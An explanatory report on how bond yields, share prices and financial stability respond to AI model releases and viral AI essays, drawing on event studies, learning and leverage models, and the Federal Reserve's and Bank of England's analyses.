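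Using survey forecasts from 89 countries and yields on inflation-linked bonds, Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth. Rates today are far below 31%. In a March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. In a January 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within ten years.

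That conclusion is about the level of interest rates, which also depends on central banks, government deficits and many other factors. The real rate could be 2.75% even if investors had never thought about AI. The change in yields when a new model appears is a better test of whether bond investors react to AI at all.

### Thirty releases from ChatGPT to GPT-5.2

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) made that comparison, and a July 2026 revision extended it. The paper covers the major releases of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out on the same day, so the sample has 30 dates. On average, long-term yields fell around a release, by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later.

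A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price, so yields fall when prices rise. When yields fall by 10 basis points, the price of a bond that makes a single payment in ten years rises by about 1%, and the price of one that pays in thirty years rises by about 3%. Some summaries get this backwards. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* correctly describes the fall in yields but then reports that bond prices fell, when investors had in fact bid them up.

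To judge whether chance could explain the fall, Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test:

1. Measure the average change in yields around the real release dates.
2. Pick random trading days instead, keeping the number in each calendar year the same (one in 2022, six in 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025), and measure the change around those.
3. Repeat the second step 5,000 times.
4. Count how often the random dates produce a change at least as extreme as the real one, and double that fraction to allow for moves in either direction. The result is the p-value.

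If 2% of the random draws show a fall at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.04. The test assumes nothing about how yields normally behave, but it assumes that release dates are random within each year. That assumption may be wrong, because one laboratory's release can lead another to release sooner. So Andrews and Farboodi ran a second test, in which they kept the real dates and shifted the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This time-shift test needs a long stretch of data after each release, so they left out every release after 7 July 2025.

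They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Around 17 releases, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, and around the other 13 it moved later. The table gives the p-values after a correction for having tested many different bonds:

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
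| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that moved forecasts earlier | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 that moved forecasts earlier | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that moved forecasts later | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 that moved forecasts later | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for lower yields is fairly strong in the three weeks on either side of a release, and for releases that seemed to bring general AI closer. The evidence that yields stay lower for six weeks is much weaker. Bigger moves in the forecast also went with bigger moves in yields over the shorter window, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 for ten-year bonds, but the correlation was only 0.15 over the longer window.

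The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks may explain some of this, since outside testers get early access to many models, but one evaluator received GPT-4.5 only a week before the public did. The early start is some reason to doubt that the releases caused the fall.

The releases also came so close together that their windows overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the period had only about 800, so the average day fell in more than two windows. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression that divides each day's change in yields among the releases whose windows include it, assuming that every release has the same pattern of effects. But thirty falls of 10 basis points would add up to 3 percentage points, and the ten-year yield ended 2025 higher than it had been when ChatGPT came out. Either something else pushed yields up by more than 3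 points in those three years, or the estimated falls are too large.

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before the release of GPT-4 and Claude 1, and frightened investors rushed into government bonds. Dropping that release date, or any other single one, leaves the results much the same, though dropping certain pairs or trios makes them statistically insignificant. The falls in long-term yields after the 17 "good" releases also remained after controls for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

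### A cut in expected growth?

The Ramsey rule can translate lower yields into beliefs about the economy. Andrews and Farboodi assume that σ is 0.5, so a one-point rise in expected consumption growth raises real interest rates by two points. They estimate that long-dated real interest rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release compared with other dates. That would imply that investors lowered their expectations of yearly consumption growth by about 0.049 points. Alternatively, investors might have lowered the yearly probability they assign to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.098 points.

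Over 30 releases, the cuts in expected growth add up to 1.47 percentage points. The US economy has grown by roughly 2% a year, so investors would have gone from expecting normal growth to expecting near-stagnation during the same three years in which they bid AI shares up to record prices. The alternative, a fall of 2.93 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, would require investors to have initially thought such an outcome quite likely. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions restrictive.

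Bond yields fell in both versions of Andrews and Farboodi's study, but the interpretation has changed. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) introduced the earlier version, which covered about half as many releases, with the single word "No". In the July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do seem to take the possibility of a transformed economy seriously, because bonds with no direct link to AI move when AI improves.

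### Open-weight models and the opposite result

Nearly all the models in that study are closed, meaning the developer keeps the parameters secret. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the analysis with 47 models released up to August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open-weight. The additions included models from Meta, Alibaba and the French company Mistral.

Between 15 trading days before a closed release and 15 days after it, the 30-year yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points relative to its trend. Around open-weight releases, it rose by 11 to 15 basis points. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the effect was about zero. This would resolve the puzzle of the missing 3 percentage points, because the effects of the two kinds of release would roughly cancel out over the years.

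The gap between the two groups, 27 to 30 basis points, has a p-value below 0.01. Björkegren also tried dividing the releases in four other ways: by the model's test score, its distance from the best model, the shift in Metaculus forecasts and, for open models, whether the developer was Chinese. None of these made a consistent difference. Testing five splits raises the chance of a fluke, but the p-value stays below 0.05 even when multiplied by five. The rise after open releases is the less certain part of the result, because in some of his checks it was hard to distinguish from the ordinary trend.

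The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around releases that moved forecasts earlier, though with less statistical significance. Björkegren's estimates imply something similar. If 30 closed releases each lower yields by 15 basis points and 14 open ones each raise them by 13, the average change is a fall of about 6 basis points.

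The Metaculus forecasts matter a great deal in one study and hardly at all in the other. When Björkegren looked at closed models alone, the fall was larger if forecasts had moved earlier, in line with Andrews and Farboodi, but the estimate was extremely imprecise. Open and closed models use much the same technology, so it would be odd if progress in one made people expect faster growth and progress in the other slower growth. Investors may care about who will profit from AI, or one kind of release may have happened to coincide with other news that moved bonds, which is a real risk with two dozen events on each side.

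### Why yields might fall on good news

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes US government debt safer. By official rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 points a year slower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in tax revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending such as pensions. Faster growth has the opposite effect, and most of the gain is available to repay lenders. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%.

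They say that yields would then fall by about 70 basis points, though a later passage gives 101 for the same scenario. On those figures, only 0.010 to 0.014 points of extra growth would lower yields by 10 basis points. That fall could therefore mean that investors had cut their growth forecast by 0.049 points or raised it by about 0.01.

If government debt had become safer, the cost of insuring it against default should have fallen around releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern. The gap between company and government bond yields should also have widened around good AI news. It did not, although AI might have made companies look safer too. Another weakness, which Kung, Lustig and Paron point out, is that Congress may return the extra revenue to voters, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003.

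Wealthy households save a larger share of their income than others do. If AI moves $100 of income from workers who would save $5 of it to shareholders who save $40, total saving rises by $35, and more money is available to buy the same supply of bonds. In a similar model by Ricardo Caballero, the extra saving lowers interest rates, which helps keep AI share prices high.

A related model by Caleb Maresca focuses on people who own few shares. They miss out on the gains from AI and their wages may lose value, so they want safe assets. In the baseline version, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. This explanation would also fit Björkegren's result, if investors expect the profits from closed models to go to the owners of a few companies and the gains from open ones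 to spread more widely. The explanation is mostly theory so far. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that she and Andrews had no specific evidence that AI benefits its investors at everyone else's expense.

*Uncertainty.* A new model may leave investors less sure what the economy will look like in twenty years, and they may buy bonds as a precaution. Doubt about the long-run growth rate compounds over time, so it should lower interest rates more for distant years than for nearer ones. Andrews and Farboodi found that rates fell by much the same amount across the whole range from ten to twenty years ahead, so uncertainty explains very little of the fall in their model. This is evidence against the explanation, but it depends on the same restrictive assumptions as the growth estimate.

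None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise after the 13 releases that moved forecasts later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were only mildly disappointing. The forecast probability on another Metaculus question, whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around those releases, and by 1.3 points around the other 17. Most of the movement came in 2022 and 2023, because forecasters later put the probability above 95% and had little room to raise it.

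AI companies are borrowing much more, which should push yields up. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026) explain in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* that financing data centres adds to the supply of long-term debt that investors have to absorb. By June 2026 US government yields were higher than at the start of the year, and Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributed this partly to the wave of new bonds. Both pooled bond studies use data that end before 2026, so the same tests on this year's releases could give a different answer. Federal Reserve policymakers disagree about how AI affects interest rates, according to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026).

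### Shares that follow the use of AI

Andrews and Farboodi also applied their method to the S&P 500 and Nvidia, and neither moved much around releases. This is weak evidence that releases don't matter for shares. If Nvidia's daily returns have a standard deviation of 3.5%, its share price typically drifts by about 27% over a 61-day window by chance alone, and the average over 30 windows by about 5%. Releases would have to move Nvidia by about 10% on average for the test to detect the effect reliably.

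Comparing shares with one another removes much of that noise. Borri and colleagues did so with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, which handled 380 trillion tokens between January 2024 and April 2026. They estimate that OpenRouter accounts for about 2% of the world's current AI use. They combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one index, which they call the AI factor.

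They then estimated how strongly each US company's shares had moved with the AI factor over the previous 13 weeks, and sorted the companies into five groups by the result. In the following week, the most exposed group beat the least exposed by 0.604% on average, or more than 30% a year.

In the five trading days after 29 releases from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by an average of 1.7%. Adjusting for company size, profitability, recent price gains and similar characteristics reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was statistically significant only at the 10% level. The study of ChatGPT's release also found that exposed firms gained. The response was weaker after 36 releases from less prominent developers.

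The adjusted figure is more reliable. AI use tends to jump when good models come out, so the most exposed companies are partly those whose shares rose around the last few releases. Their shares may have risen again around the next one because investors expect them to gain whenever AI improves, but rising shares often keep rising for a while regardless of the news. Like the fall in bond yields, the gap also began before the releases.

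Much of the return came outside the weeks with a major release. When Borri and colleagues left those weeks out, the most exposed group still outperformed by 0.343% a week (t = 2.15). If the 29 releases fell in 29 different weeks of the 108 in the sample, the gap averaged about 1.3% in release weeks, and the other weeks supplied a little over 40% of the total. This may be because AI kept advancing faster than investors expected, and they learned of it from sales figures and customers as well as from new models. Investors may instead demand a higher return for holding shares that depend on AI, which would accrue every week, but this seems less likely because 30% a year is a very large reward for risk and two years is a short sample.

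The ranking of companies by exposure also differs from the one in popular stories. AppLovin had the most positive exposure in the S&P 500, yet its shares plunged in the February 2026 sell-off of companies that AI might replace. Technology companies as a group had an average exposure close to zero. Whether a company sounds like an AI company would therefore have been a poor guide to how its shares moved with AI use.

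As with bonds, the result depended on the kind of model. The weekly gap was 0.516% when Borri and colleagues measured exposure by the use of closed models, and 0.230% when they measured it by the use of open-weight models.

### Releases and viral stories

A new model brings both facts, such as test scores and prices, and talk about the model. Studies that pool many releases measure the combined effect of the two. They are evidence that long-term bonds, and the relative prices of exposed and unexposed shares, respond to news about what AI can do. Isolating the effect of the story would require comparing pairs of releases that improved AI by similar amounts, where only one went viral, and none of these studies does that. The Metaculus split comes closest, but it reflects the opinions of forecasters, a small and unusually attentive group.

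When Borri and colleagues controlled for Google searches about AI in estimating each company's exposure, the weekly return gap was 0.691%, slightly larger than without that control. Hype therefore probably doesn't fully explain the returns of the most exposed companies. However, weekly search totals combine interest in new models, lawsuits and frightening essays, so this result can't isolate the effect of any particular story.

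The release dates are also a problem. Prices moved a week after DeepSeek released R1, when the story spread, and Andrews and Farboodi leave R1 out of their main sample. They do include Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released on 30 January 2025, and OpenAI's o3-mini, released a day later. The windows around both releases include 27 January, when Nvidia's shares crashed and the ten-year yield fell. The regression therefore counts part of the DeepSeek panic as a response to two American models that had not yet come out.

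## The cases compared, and the bias in how they were chosen

Pooled studies cover model releases, but many famous AI market moves followed a contract, an essay or an election. Those moves can only be compared case by case, using the same five questions for each.

| Event | New information | When prices moved | What moved most | Other news | Did the move last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Yes | Over two weeks | Firms whose staff do work it can speed up | Fed signalled smaller rate rises | Yes, for at least three months |
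| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Mostly a week old | A week late | Chips, data-centre equipment, power | Company results, Fed meeting | Nasdaq 100 recovered in days, Nvidia more slowly |
| Oracle's backlog, September 2025 | Yes | Next day | Oracle | Little | No, gone in four months |
| AMD's OpenAI order, October 2025 | Yes | Same day | AMD | Little | Yes, a year later |
| Anthropic's plug-ins, February 2026 | Little | Second trading day | Legal publishers | Software shares already falling | Until April, then recovered |
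| Citrini essay, February 2026 | None | Next day, after a flat opening | Software, IBM, card lenders | Tariffs, Anthropic's COBOL post | Unclear |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Yes | At once | Rival Chinese laboratories | Chip sell-off, war, company results | Unclear |
| Call for a slowdown, September 2026 | Some | Next trading day | Chipmakers fell, cloud companies rose | Oil, interest rates, OpenAI's listing | No, reversed in about a week |
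| US midterms, November 2026 | Yes | Builders next day, chipmakers a day later | Builders, power, chips | Weak chip results | Shares were lower still on 20 November |
| OpenAI revenue report, December 2026 | Yes | Within hours | SoftBank, Oracle, chips | Nvidia's late accounts, US jobs | Too early to tell |

In nearly every case, the shares closest to the news moved most, which is hard to explain if the stories were only excuses for a general fall. The Citrini essay is the exception. *Bearish blog post batters the market* (Arender, 2026) quotes a former Morgan Stanley analyst as saying that "every stock that got mentioned got mauled", but shares in similar companies that Citrini left out fell at least as far.

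Prices moved fastest when a company announced something about itself, as Oracle and AMD did. They moved more slowly when investors had to work out what an announcement meant for another company, such as Nvidia after R1 or Thomson Reuters after the plug-ins. Kimi K3 was an exception, because Zhipu's shares fell at once on a rival's news. Investors may have reacted faster because they had already seen in January 2025 what a strong Chinese model could do to share prices.

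The table also doesn't show that moves based on facts last while moves based on stories reverse. Oracle published the clearest numbers of any case but lost its whole gain. The plug-ins contained very little news, yet the fall that followed them continued for two more months.

### Widely read stories that left little trace

All ten cases are in the table because prices moved. Suppose AI stories have no effect, and the index's daily return follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. Someone who remembers only the stories that came out on days when the index fell by at least 1% will find an average fall of 1.5%. If each story instead lowers the day's return by 0.2 percentage points, the average fall on the remembered days is almost the same, at 1.6%. The share of stories that come out on such days differs more, at about 16% if stories have no effect and 21% if they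 do, but measuring that share requires counting the stories that people forgot.

The warning that Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu gave about volatile markets applies here too, because frightening essays probably spread faster when investors are already nervous.

The comparison should therefore include stories that became famous for other reasons. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Elon Musk and, eventually, more than 30,000 other people signed it. On 29 March, when the letter was widely reported, the S&P 500 rose 1.4% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.8% (Choe, 2023, *Stocks rally on Wall Street as bank fears ease further*). The Philadelphia semiconductor index rose 3.3% (Business Today, 2023), even though a pause would have hurt chipmakers most. Fear of a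 banking crisis was fading, and the memory-chip maker Micron was up 7.3% that morning after forecasting that AI would raise its sales (Kitco, 2023). This other news could have hidden a small effect of the letter, but not a large one.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly surpass humans, came out on 3 April 2025. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* round-up of reactions, and US Vice-President JD Vance later said that he had read it. The S&P 500 fell 4.8% on the day of publication, its biggest fall since June 2020, and the Nasdaq fell 6%. The obvious cause was Trump's tariffs, as Axios reported in *Trump tariffs send stocks spiraling to worst day in 5 years* (2025), and a forecast of rapid AI progress should if anything have helped chip shares. But if the scenario had come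 out on a day with little other news when the index happened to lose 1%, many people might now blame it for the fall.

The August 2025 report that 95% of company AI pilots fail is a less clear-cut case. Researchers at MIT's NANDA initiative had interviewed 150 executives, surveyed 350 employees and examined 300 projects, and found that only 5% of pilots produced a measurable saving or profit. On 19 August Nvidia fell 3.5% and Palantir, a data-analysis company, nearly 10%, according to Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI*. Sam Altman had just said that AI start-ups were in a bubble. Briefly's *Experts say the market's AI anxiety will 'punish those chasing the froth'* also mentioned a short seller's renewed attack on Palantir and lay-offs in Oracle's cloud division. A strategist at the bank UBS named the report as one possible cause of the falls, but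 high share prices may have been a larger one, according to Value the Markets' *Wall Street falls as Nvidia, Palantir and other AI stars keep sinking*. Nvidia had risen 35.5% since the start of the year. If its daily standard deviation is 3.5%, as assumed earlier, its fall was ordinary.

Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, published *Something Big Is Happening* on X in the second week of February 2026. He warned that AI was about to transform office work and compared the moment to February 2020, just before most people noticed Covid. The essay had over 20 million views within a day and 65 million after two, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, and Wikipedia's article on the essay puts the later total above 80 million. The first-day figure is close to Citrini's 19 million views, and Fortune (2026) called the two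 essays similar in reach and tone.

Shares did fall that week, and the S&P 500 lost 1.6% on 12 February, but Choe didn't mention Shumer in his report on that day. The Wall Street Journal's *Worries About AI Disruptions Fuel Stock Slide* linked the falls in insurance, wealth management and freight to three separate announcements. Shares in the freight broker C.H. Robinson fell about 15%. Shumer's warning applied to all office work, so if it had driven the selling, those industries should have fallen together, not each on the day of its own announcement. The essay may still have made investors quicker to sell.

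So the number of readers is a poor guide to the effect on prices. Of the four pieces that offered little besides argument (the letter, *AI 2027*, Shumer's essay and Citrini's), only Citrini's plausibly moved share prices, mostly those of card lenders and DoorDash. This may be because Citrini wrote for investors and described how particular companies would lose money, while the others wrote mainly about society, but four stories are far too few to establish that.

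### Investors learning about an uncertain technology

The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi have argued that share prices can swing wildly during a technological revolution even if investors are rational. Nobody knows at first how productive the technology will be, so each piece of evidence deserves a lot of weight. If investors start with a growth forecast and then see a noisy signal about growth, the best new forecast is

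new forecast = old forecast + w × (signal − old forecast)

w = u²/(u² + n²)

where u is the standard deviation of their uncertainty about growth and n is that of the noise in the signal. Suppose the forecast is 5%, the signal points to 4%, and n is 1 percentage point. For an AI company with u of 1 point, w is 0.5 and the forecast drops to 4.5%, which cuts the price by 14% if r is 8%. For an established business with u of 0.25 points, w is only 0.06 and the same signal cuts the price by about 2%.

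Investors have little hard evidence about AI's effect on profits, so u is probably large. *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (Irish Times) cites a Goldman Sachs finding that 70% of S&P 500 companies had mentioned AI on earnings calls but only two had quantified its effect on their earnings. Some valuations also depend on unlikely extremes. In the model of *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a paper written by AI agents, investors buy AI shares partly as insurance against losing their own incomes to AI, and a 1% chance of a sudden leap in AI roughly doubles the price-dividend ratio of AI shares relative to that of other shares. If that premium is proportional to the probability, lowering the chance from 1% to 0.9% would cut AI share prices by about 5%. A well-argued essay might easily change someone's estimate of the chance by 0.1 percentage points.

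Pástor and Veronesi's theory also offers a reason why good news about AI can lower stock prices. While a technology is used only on a small scale, investors can avoid most of the risk that it fails by spreading their money across other investments. Once the whole economy is likely to adopt it, they can no longer avoid that risk, so they demand a higher return and prices fall.

If investors are learning rationally, prices should not reverse predictably, because investors could profit from any reversal they could predict. Trading volume can also stay normal, since investors who all revise their views in the same direction have little reason to trade with one another. Gong found something like this around 27 January 2026, when Anthropic promoted its tools for services firms. Vendors that earn money from old computer systems lagged the comparison group by 2.2% over three days, with no unusual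 volume.

The contrast between March 2023 and September 2026 fits this theory well. Both times, prominent people called for slower AI development. Most of those who signed the 2023 letter could not slow it themselves, but in 2026 the heads of the laboratories were talking about their own spending, and chip shares fell. The gains that followed ChatGPT and AMD's order also fit, because they lasted.

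But rational investors should react less each time evidence is repeated. In the example, w is 1/2 for the first signal, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third. According to Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, the consultancy Capgemini had found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global had found that companies abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. Neither survey hurt the market. The three surveys measured different things, but if the MIT report did cause a sell-off, learning is a poor explanation for it. Learning is also a poor explanation for the fall in freight shares after a former karaoke company's press release, which followed weeks of similar scares.

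### Overreaction

If investors overreact to vivid stories, prices should partly reverse within days or weeks, and volume should be heavy because excited investors trade with calmer ones. LeCompte's *Pump-and-Dump via Twitter* summarises a study by Thomas Renault that found a clear example of such a reversal. When Twitter posts about tiny US companies surged, their shares earned an abnormal return of 6.5% that day and lost 2.5% over the next five days.

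The rebounds after R1 and after the call for a slowdown look similar, although new information arrived before the second one. In early 2026, *An AI Minefield* (Sosnick, 2026) blamed a momentum-driven market for the outsized falls in software, insurance and property shares. Opening Bell Daily pointed out that within about two months, investors had gone from fearing an AI bubble to fearing that AI would make whole industries obsolete. Very little had happened in that time to justify the change, but the two fears concern different shares, and investors can reasonably worry about both at once.

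Gong's three-day totals of excess volume imply that daily trading in late February 2026 averaged about 28% above normal for the vendors, 13% for financial companies and 26% for the comparison group of software and infrastructure firms. The comparison firms were not supposed to be affected by the COBOL post, so their volume suggests a broad rush to trade. Heavy trading doesn't prove that the prices were wrong, because investors who disagree about AI would also trade heavily.

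The market's average response to a new model doesn't fit overreaction. After adjusting for the market, Borri and colleagues found that the shares most exposed to AI use beat the least exposed by 0.7% over the day of a major release and the day after, and by 1.2% by the fifth day. If investors usually overreacted, the gap should have shrunk. Its growth is consistent with investors taking several days to absorb the news.

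### Crowded positions and borrowed money

Similar stories may also have different effects because different investors own the shares at the time. Suppose a fund buys $40 billion of shares with $10 billion of its investors' money and $30 billion of borrowed money, so its leverage is four. If the shares fall 10%, they are worth $36 billion and the investors' part falls to $6 billion, which raises the leverage to six. To get back to four, the fund has to sell $12 billion of shares, a third of what it owns. Its selling lowers prices further, which can force other funds with the same shares to sell.

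This happened to Situational Awareness, the hedge fund of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in July 2026. The fund bought chip, memory, data-centre and power companies and bet against software companies. According to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), it had about $45 billion at its peak early that month, and its leverage on listed shares reached as much as four. Both bets then lost money. The memory-chip maker Sandisk, which had risen 858% in the first half of the year, lost almost half its value in July, and the fund had to sell billions of dollars of shares to satisfy its lenders, according to Fortune (2026). Meanwhile, *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) reported that software shares such as Adobe rose sharply. To end a bet against a share, a fund has to buy it back, so unwinding these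 trades would itself push software shares up and chip shares down, whatever the news about AI.

By the end of July the portfolio had lost 67%, and Sen and Saini reported for Reuters that the fund had sold most of its shares to the investment firm Citadel. The trading firm Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion that month as the fund's troubles lowered prices across the market, a person familiar with the matter told Fortune (2026). Falling prices also hurt the fund, so nobody can say how much of the decline it caused.

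AI infrastructure shares turned down sharply around 10 July, before Kimi K3 came out on the 16th. A Goldman Sachs note of 8 July, covered in Finimize's *AI Trade Unwind Hands Quant Funds Their Worst Run Since August* (2026), already described investors unwinding crowded technology bets and computer-driven funds cutting their borrowing. This unwinding probably caused much of the fall in chip shares that Taboga measured, but it doesn't explain Zhipu's fall.

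The fund itself grew out of a viral story, a series of essays Aschenbrenner published in 2024 predicting rapid AI progress. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, described how he turned them into a fund with $1.5 billion. Stories may therefore affect prices slowly, by drawing borrowed money into the same few shares, and an event study of the day the essays were published would not detect this effect.

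Options can amplify a move in a similar way. A dealer who has sold options on a share usually hedges by trading the share, and has to sell more of it as the price falls and buy more as it rises. Programs that trade on headlines can react within seconds, so they could explain a sudden drop after a news report, but not the week between R1's release and Nvidia's fall, or the full day of trading before the plug-ins affected share prices.

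Forced selling should produce heavy volume, falls in crowded shares with little connection to the story, and a rebound once the selling ends. It fits July 2026 best, since Nvidia's shares recovered to a peak in October. Forced selling could also explain why chip shares fell hardest on 5 November, a day after the election results. Brokers often demand more cash from their clients after the market closes, so a fund that lost heavily on power and data-centre shares on the day of the results might have had to sell its chip shares the next day. Brokers' records of these demands that week could confirm whether this happened.

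## From a fall in AI shares to a financial crisis: the possible channels

Forced selling cost the hedge fund Situational Awareness two-thirds of its value in July 2026 and probably deepened the fall in chip shares, but it did not cause a financial crisis. A crisis also hurts people who own no AI shares. According to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), a financial system is stable when banks, other lenders and markets can provide the financing that households and businesses need, even after a bad shock. By that definition, the system can stay stable even when share prices fall a long way.

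The Federal Reserve separates shocks, which are hard to predict, from vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that make a shock worse. It monitors overpriced assets, heavy household and business debt, heavy borrowing by financial firms, and funding that investors can withdraw at short notice. A viral story about AI could be a shock. Officials can't predict which essay will spread, but they can estimate how much damage a sudden loss of confidence in AI would do, whatever the cause.

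### Why a fall in share prices alone is rarely a crisis

A company owes its shareholders nothing when its share price falls. Someone who used savings to buy $100 of shares that fall to $80 is $20 poorer, and the loss usually affects no one else. A bank's losses can spread to other people. If a bank has made $100 of loans with $92 from depositors and $8 from its own shareholders, a 10% loss on the loans leaves it with $90, which is less than it owes the depositors. They then have good reason to withdraw their money at once, and the bank has to stop lending.

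Between March 2000 and October 2002 the Nasdaq Composite lost more than three-quarters of its value, but the US had only a mild recession and no banking crisis. The mortgage losses of 2007–09 were much smaller in dollars but did far more harm, because banks and other lenders had bought the mortgages largely with borrowed money.

A fall in AI shares could cause a crisis if borrowers failed and their lenders lost money, if investors with debts had to sell other assets, or if households and companies cut their spending so much that many other borrowers failed.

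In the week to 20 November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in value, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of England found that some hedge funds had amplified the recent falls by reducing their borrowing, but the effect on other markets was limited. Prices partly rebounded the following week. This episode is good evidence that the financial system can cope with a 10% fall in a week, but weaker evidence that it could cope with a 40% fall lasting two years.

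### Index funds and forced selling

Seven technology companies make up about 35% of the S&P 500, so anyone saving for retirement in an S&P 500 fund has made a large bet on AI, perhaps without meaning to.

Index funds by themselves do little to amplify a fall. If Nvidia's price drops 20%, its weight in the index and its weight in the fund shrink together, so the fund doesn't need to trade. It has to sell only when its investors withdraw money. For every $1,000 they take out, an S&P 500 fund sells about $350 of the seven big companies and $650 of everything else, including supermarkets and drug makers. Index funds can thus spread a panic about AI to companies that have little to do with it.

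Leveraged funds, which use borrowing or derivatives to multiply the daily return of a share or an index, do amplify falls. Suppose a fund has E dollars of its investors' money and promises L times the daily return, so it holds assets worth L × E. If the price falls by a fraction d, the fund has to sell

L × (L − 1) × d × E

to get back to its promised multiple. A fund with $1 billion that promises twice the daily return has to sell $200 million of assets after a 10% fall, and one that promises three times the return has to sell $600 million.

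A crash in the silver market shows how far such selling can go. The price of silver doubled in 2025, rose by more than half in January 2026 and then fell by almost 30% in one day. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) thought the crash was hard to explain by changes in economic conditions. It blamed leveraged funds, trend-following investors and margin calls, which are demands for more cash from people who have bet with borrowed money. Several exchanges also raised their cash requirements during the crash, which forced more people to sell. But the BIS reported that credit markets stayed fairly stable during those months, so even a crash that large need not spread.

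Forced selling is more dangerous when it reaches government bonds, because their yields affect what everyone else pays to borrow, and many financial firms use the bonds as security for loans. A hedge fund that needs cash quickly sells whatever it can, and government bonds are among the easiest assets to sell. The Bank of England warned that heavy losses on shares could lead investors to sell them. Hedge-fund borrowing is at its highest since records began in 2013, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the Fed's November report. Hedge funds helped push up French yields when they cut their holdings of French government bonds in 2026, but the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little effect on British bonds.

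### Household wealth and spending

People spend less when they feel poorer. The Federal Reserve valued listed US shares at $83 trillion at the end of 2025. Suppose American households own 60% of them, directly or through funds and pensions, and cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar they lose, which is in the range economists usually assume. A lasting 20% fall in share prices would cost households about $10 trillion and reduce their yearly spending by about $300 billion, or about 1% of US output. That could turn slow growth into a recession, but it would not by itself stop banks from lending.

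On the same assumptions, the fall of nearly $600 billion on 23 February 2026 would have reduced yearly spending by about $11 billion if people had expected the loss to last. The Citrini essay accounted for perhaps a tenth to a third of that fall, so it would have reduced spending by $1 billion to $4 billion, too little to show up in economic statistics.

Companies would also cut investment, which may matter more because AI spending has been an important source of US growth in 2026. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *聯儲局調查*, another summary of the Fed's November report, describes the concern that an unexpected drop in profits could lower share prices, make credit scarcer and reduce investment, all of which would slow the economy.

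A recession becomes a financial crisis more easily if households have large debts, as they did in 2007. The Federal Reserve found in May 2026 that the debt of US households and businesses, relative to the size of the economy, was at its lowest since the early 2000s. People with strong credit records owed most of the household debt. More people than usual were behind on car loans and credit cards, but these borrowers probably own few shares.

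Few homeowners were behind on their mortgages, and most owed much less than their home was worth. In the Citrini essay, well-paid borrowers lose their jobs and stop paying their mortgages. Even if many did lose their jobs, most could sell their homes and repay their loans unless house prices fell a long way first.

### Data-centre debt

In late 2025 Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said that losses from a change in sentiment could grow if AI firms borrowed much more, Treasury Today reported. They have since borrowed heavily. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of global bond sales by investment-grade companies, those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default.

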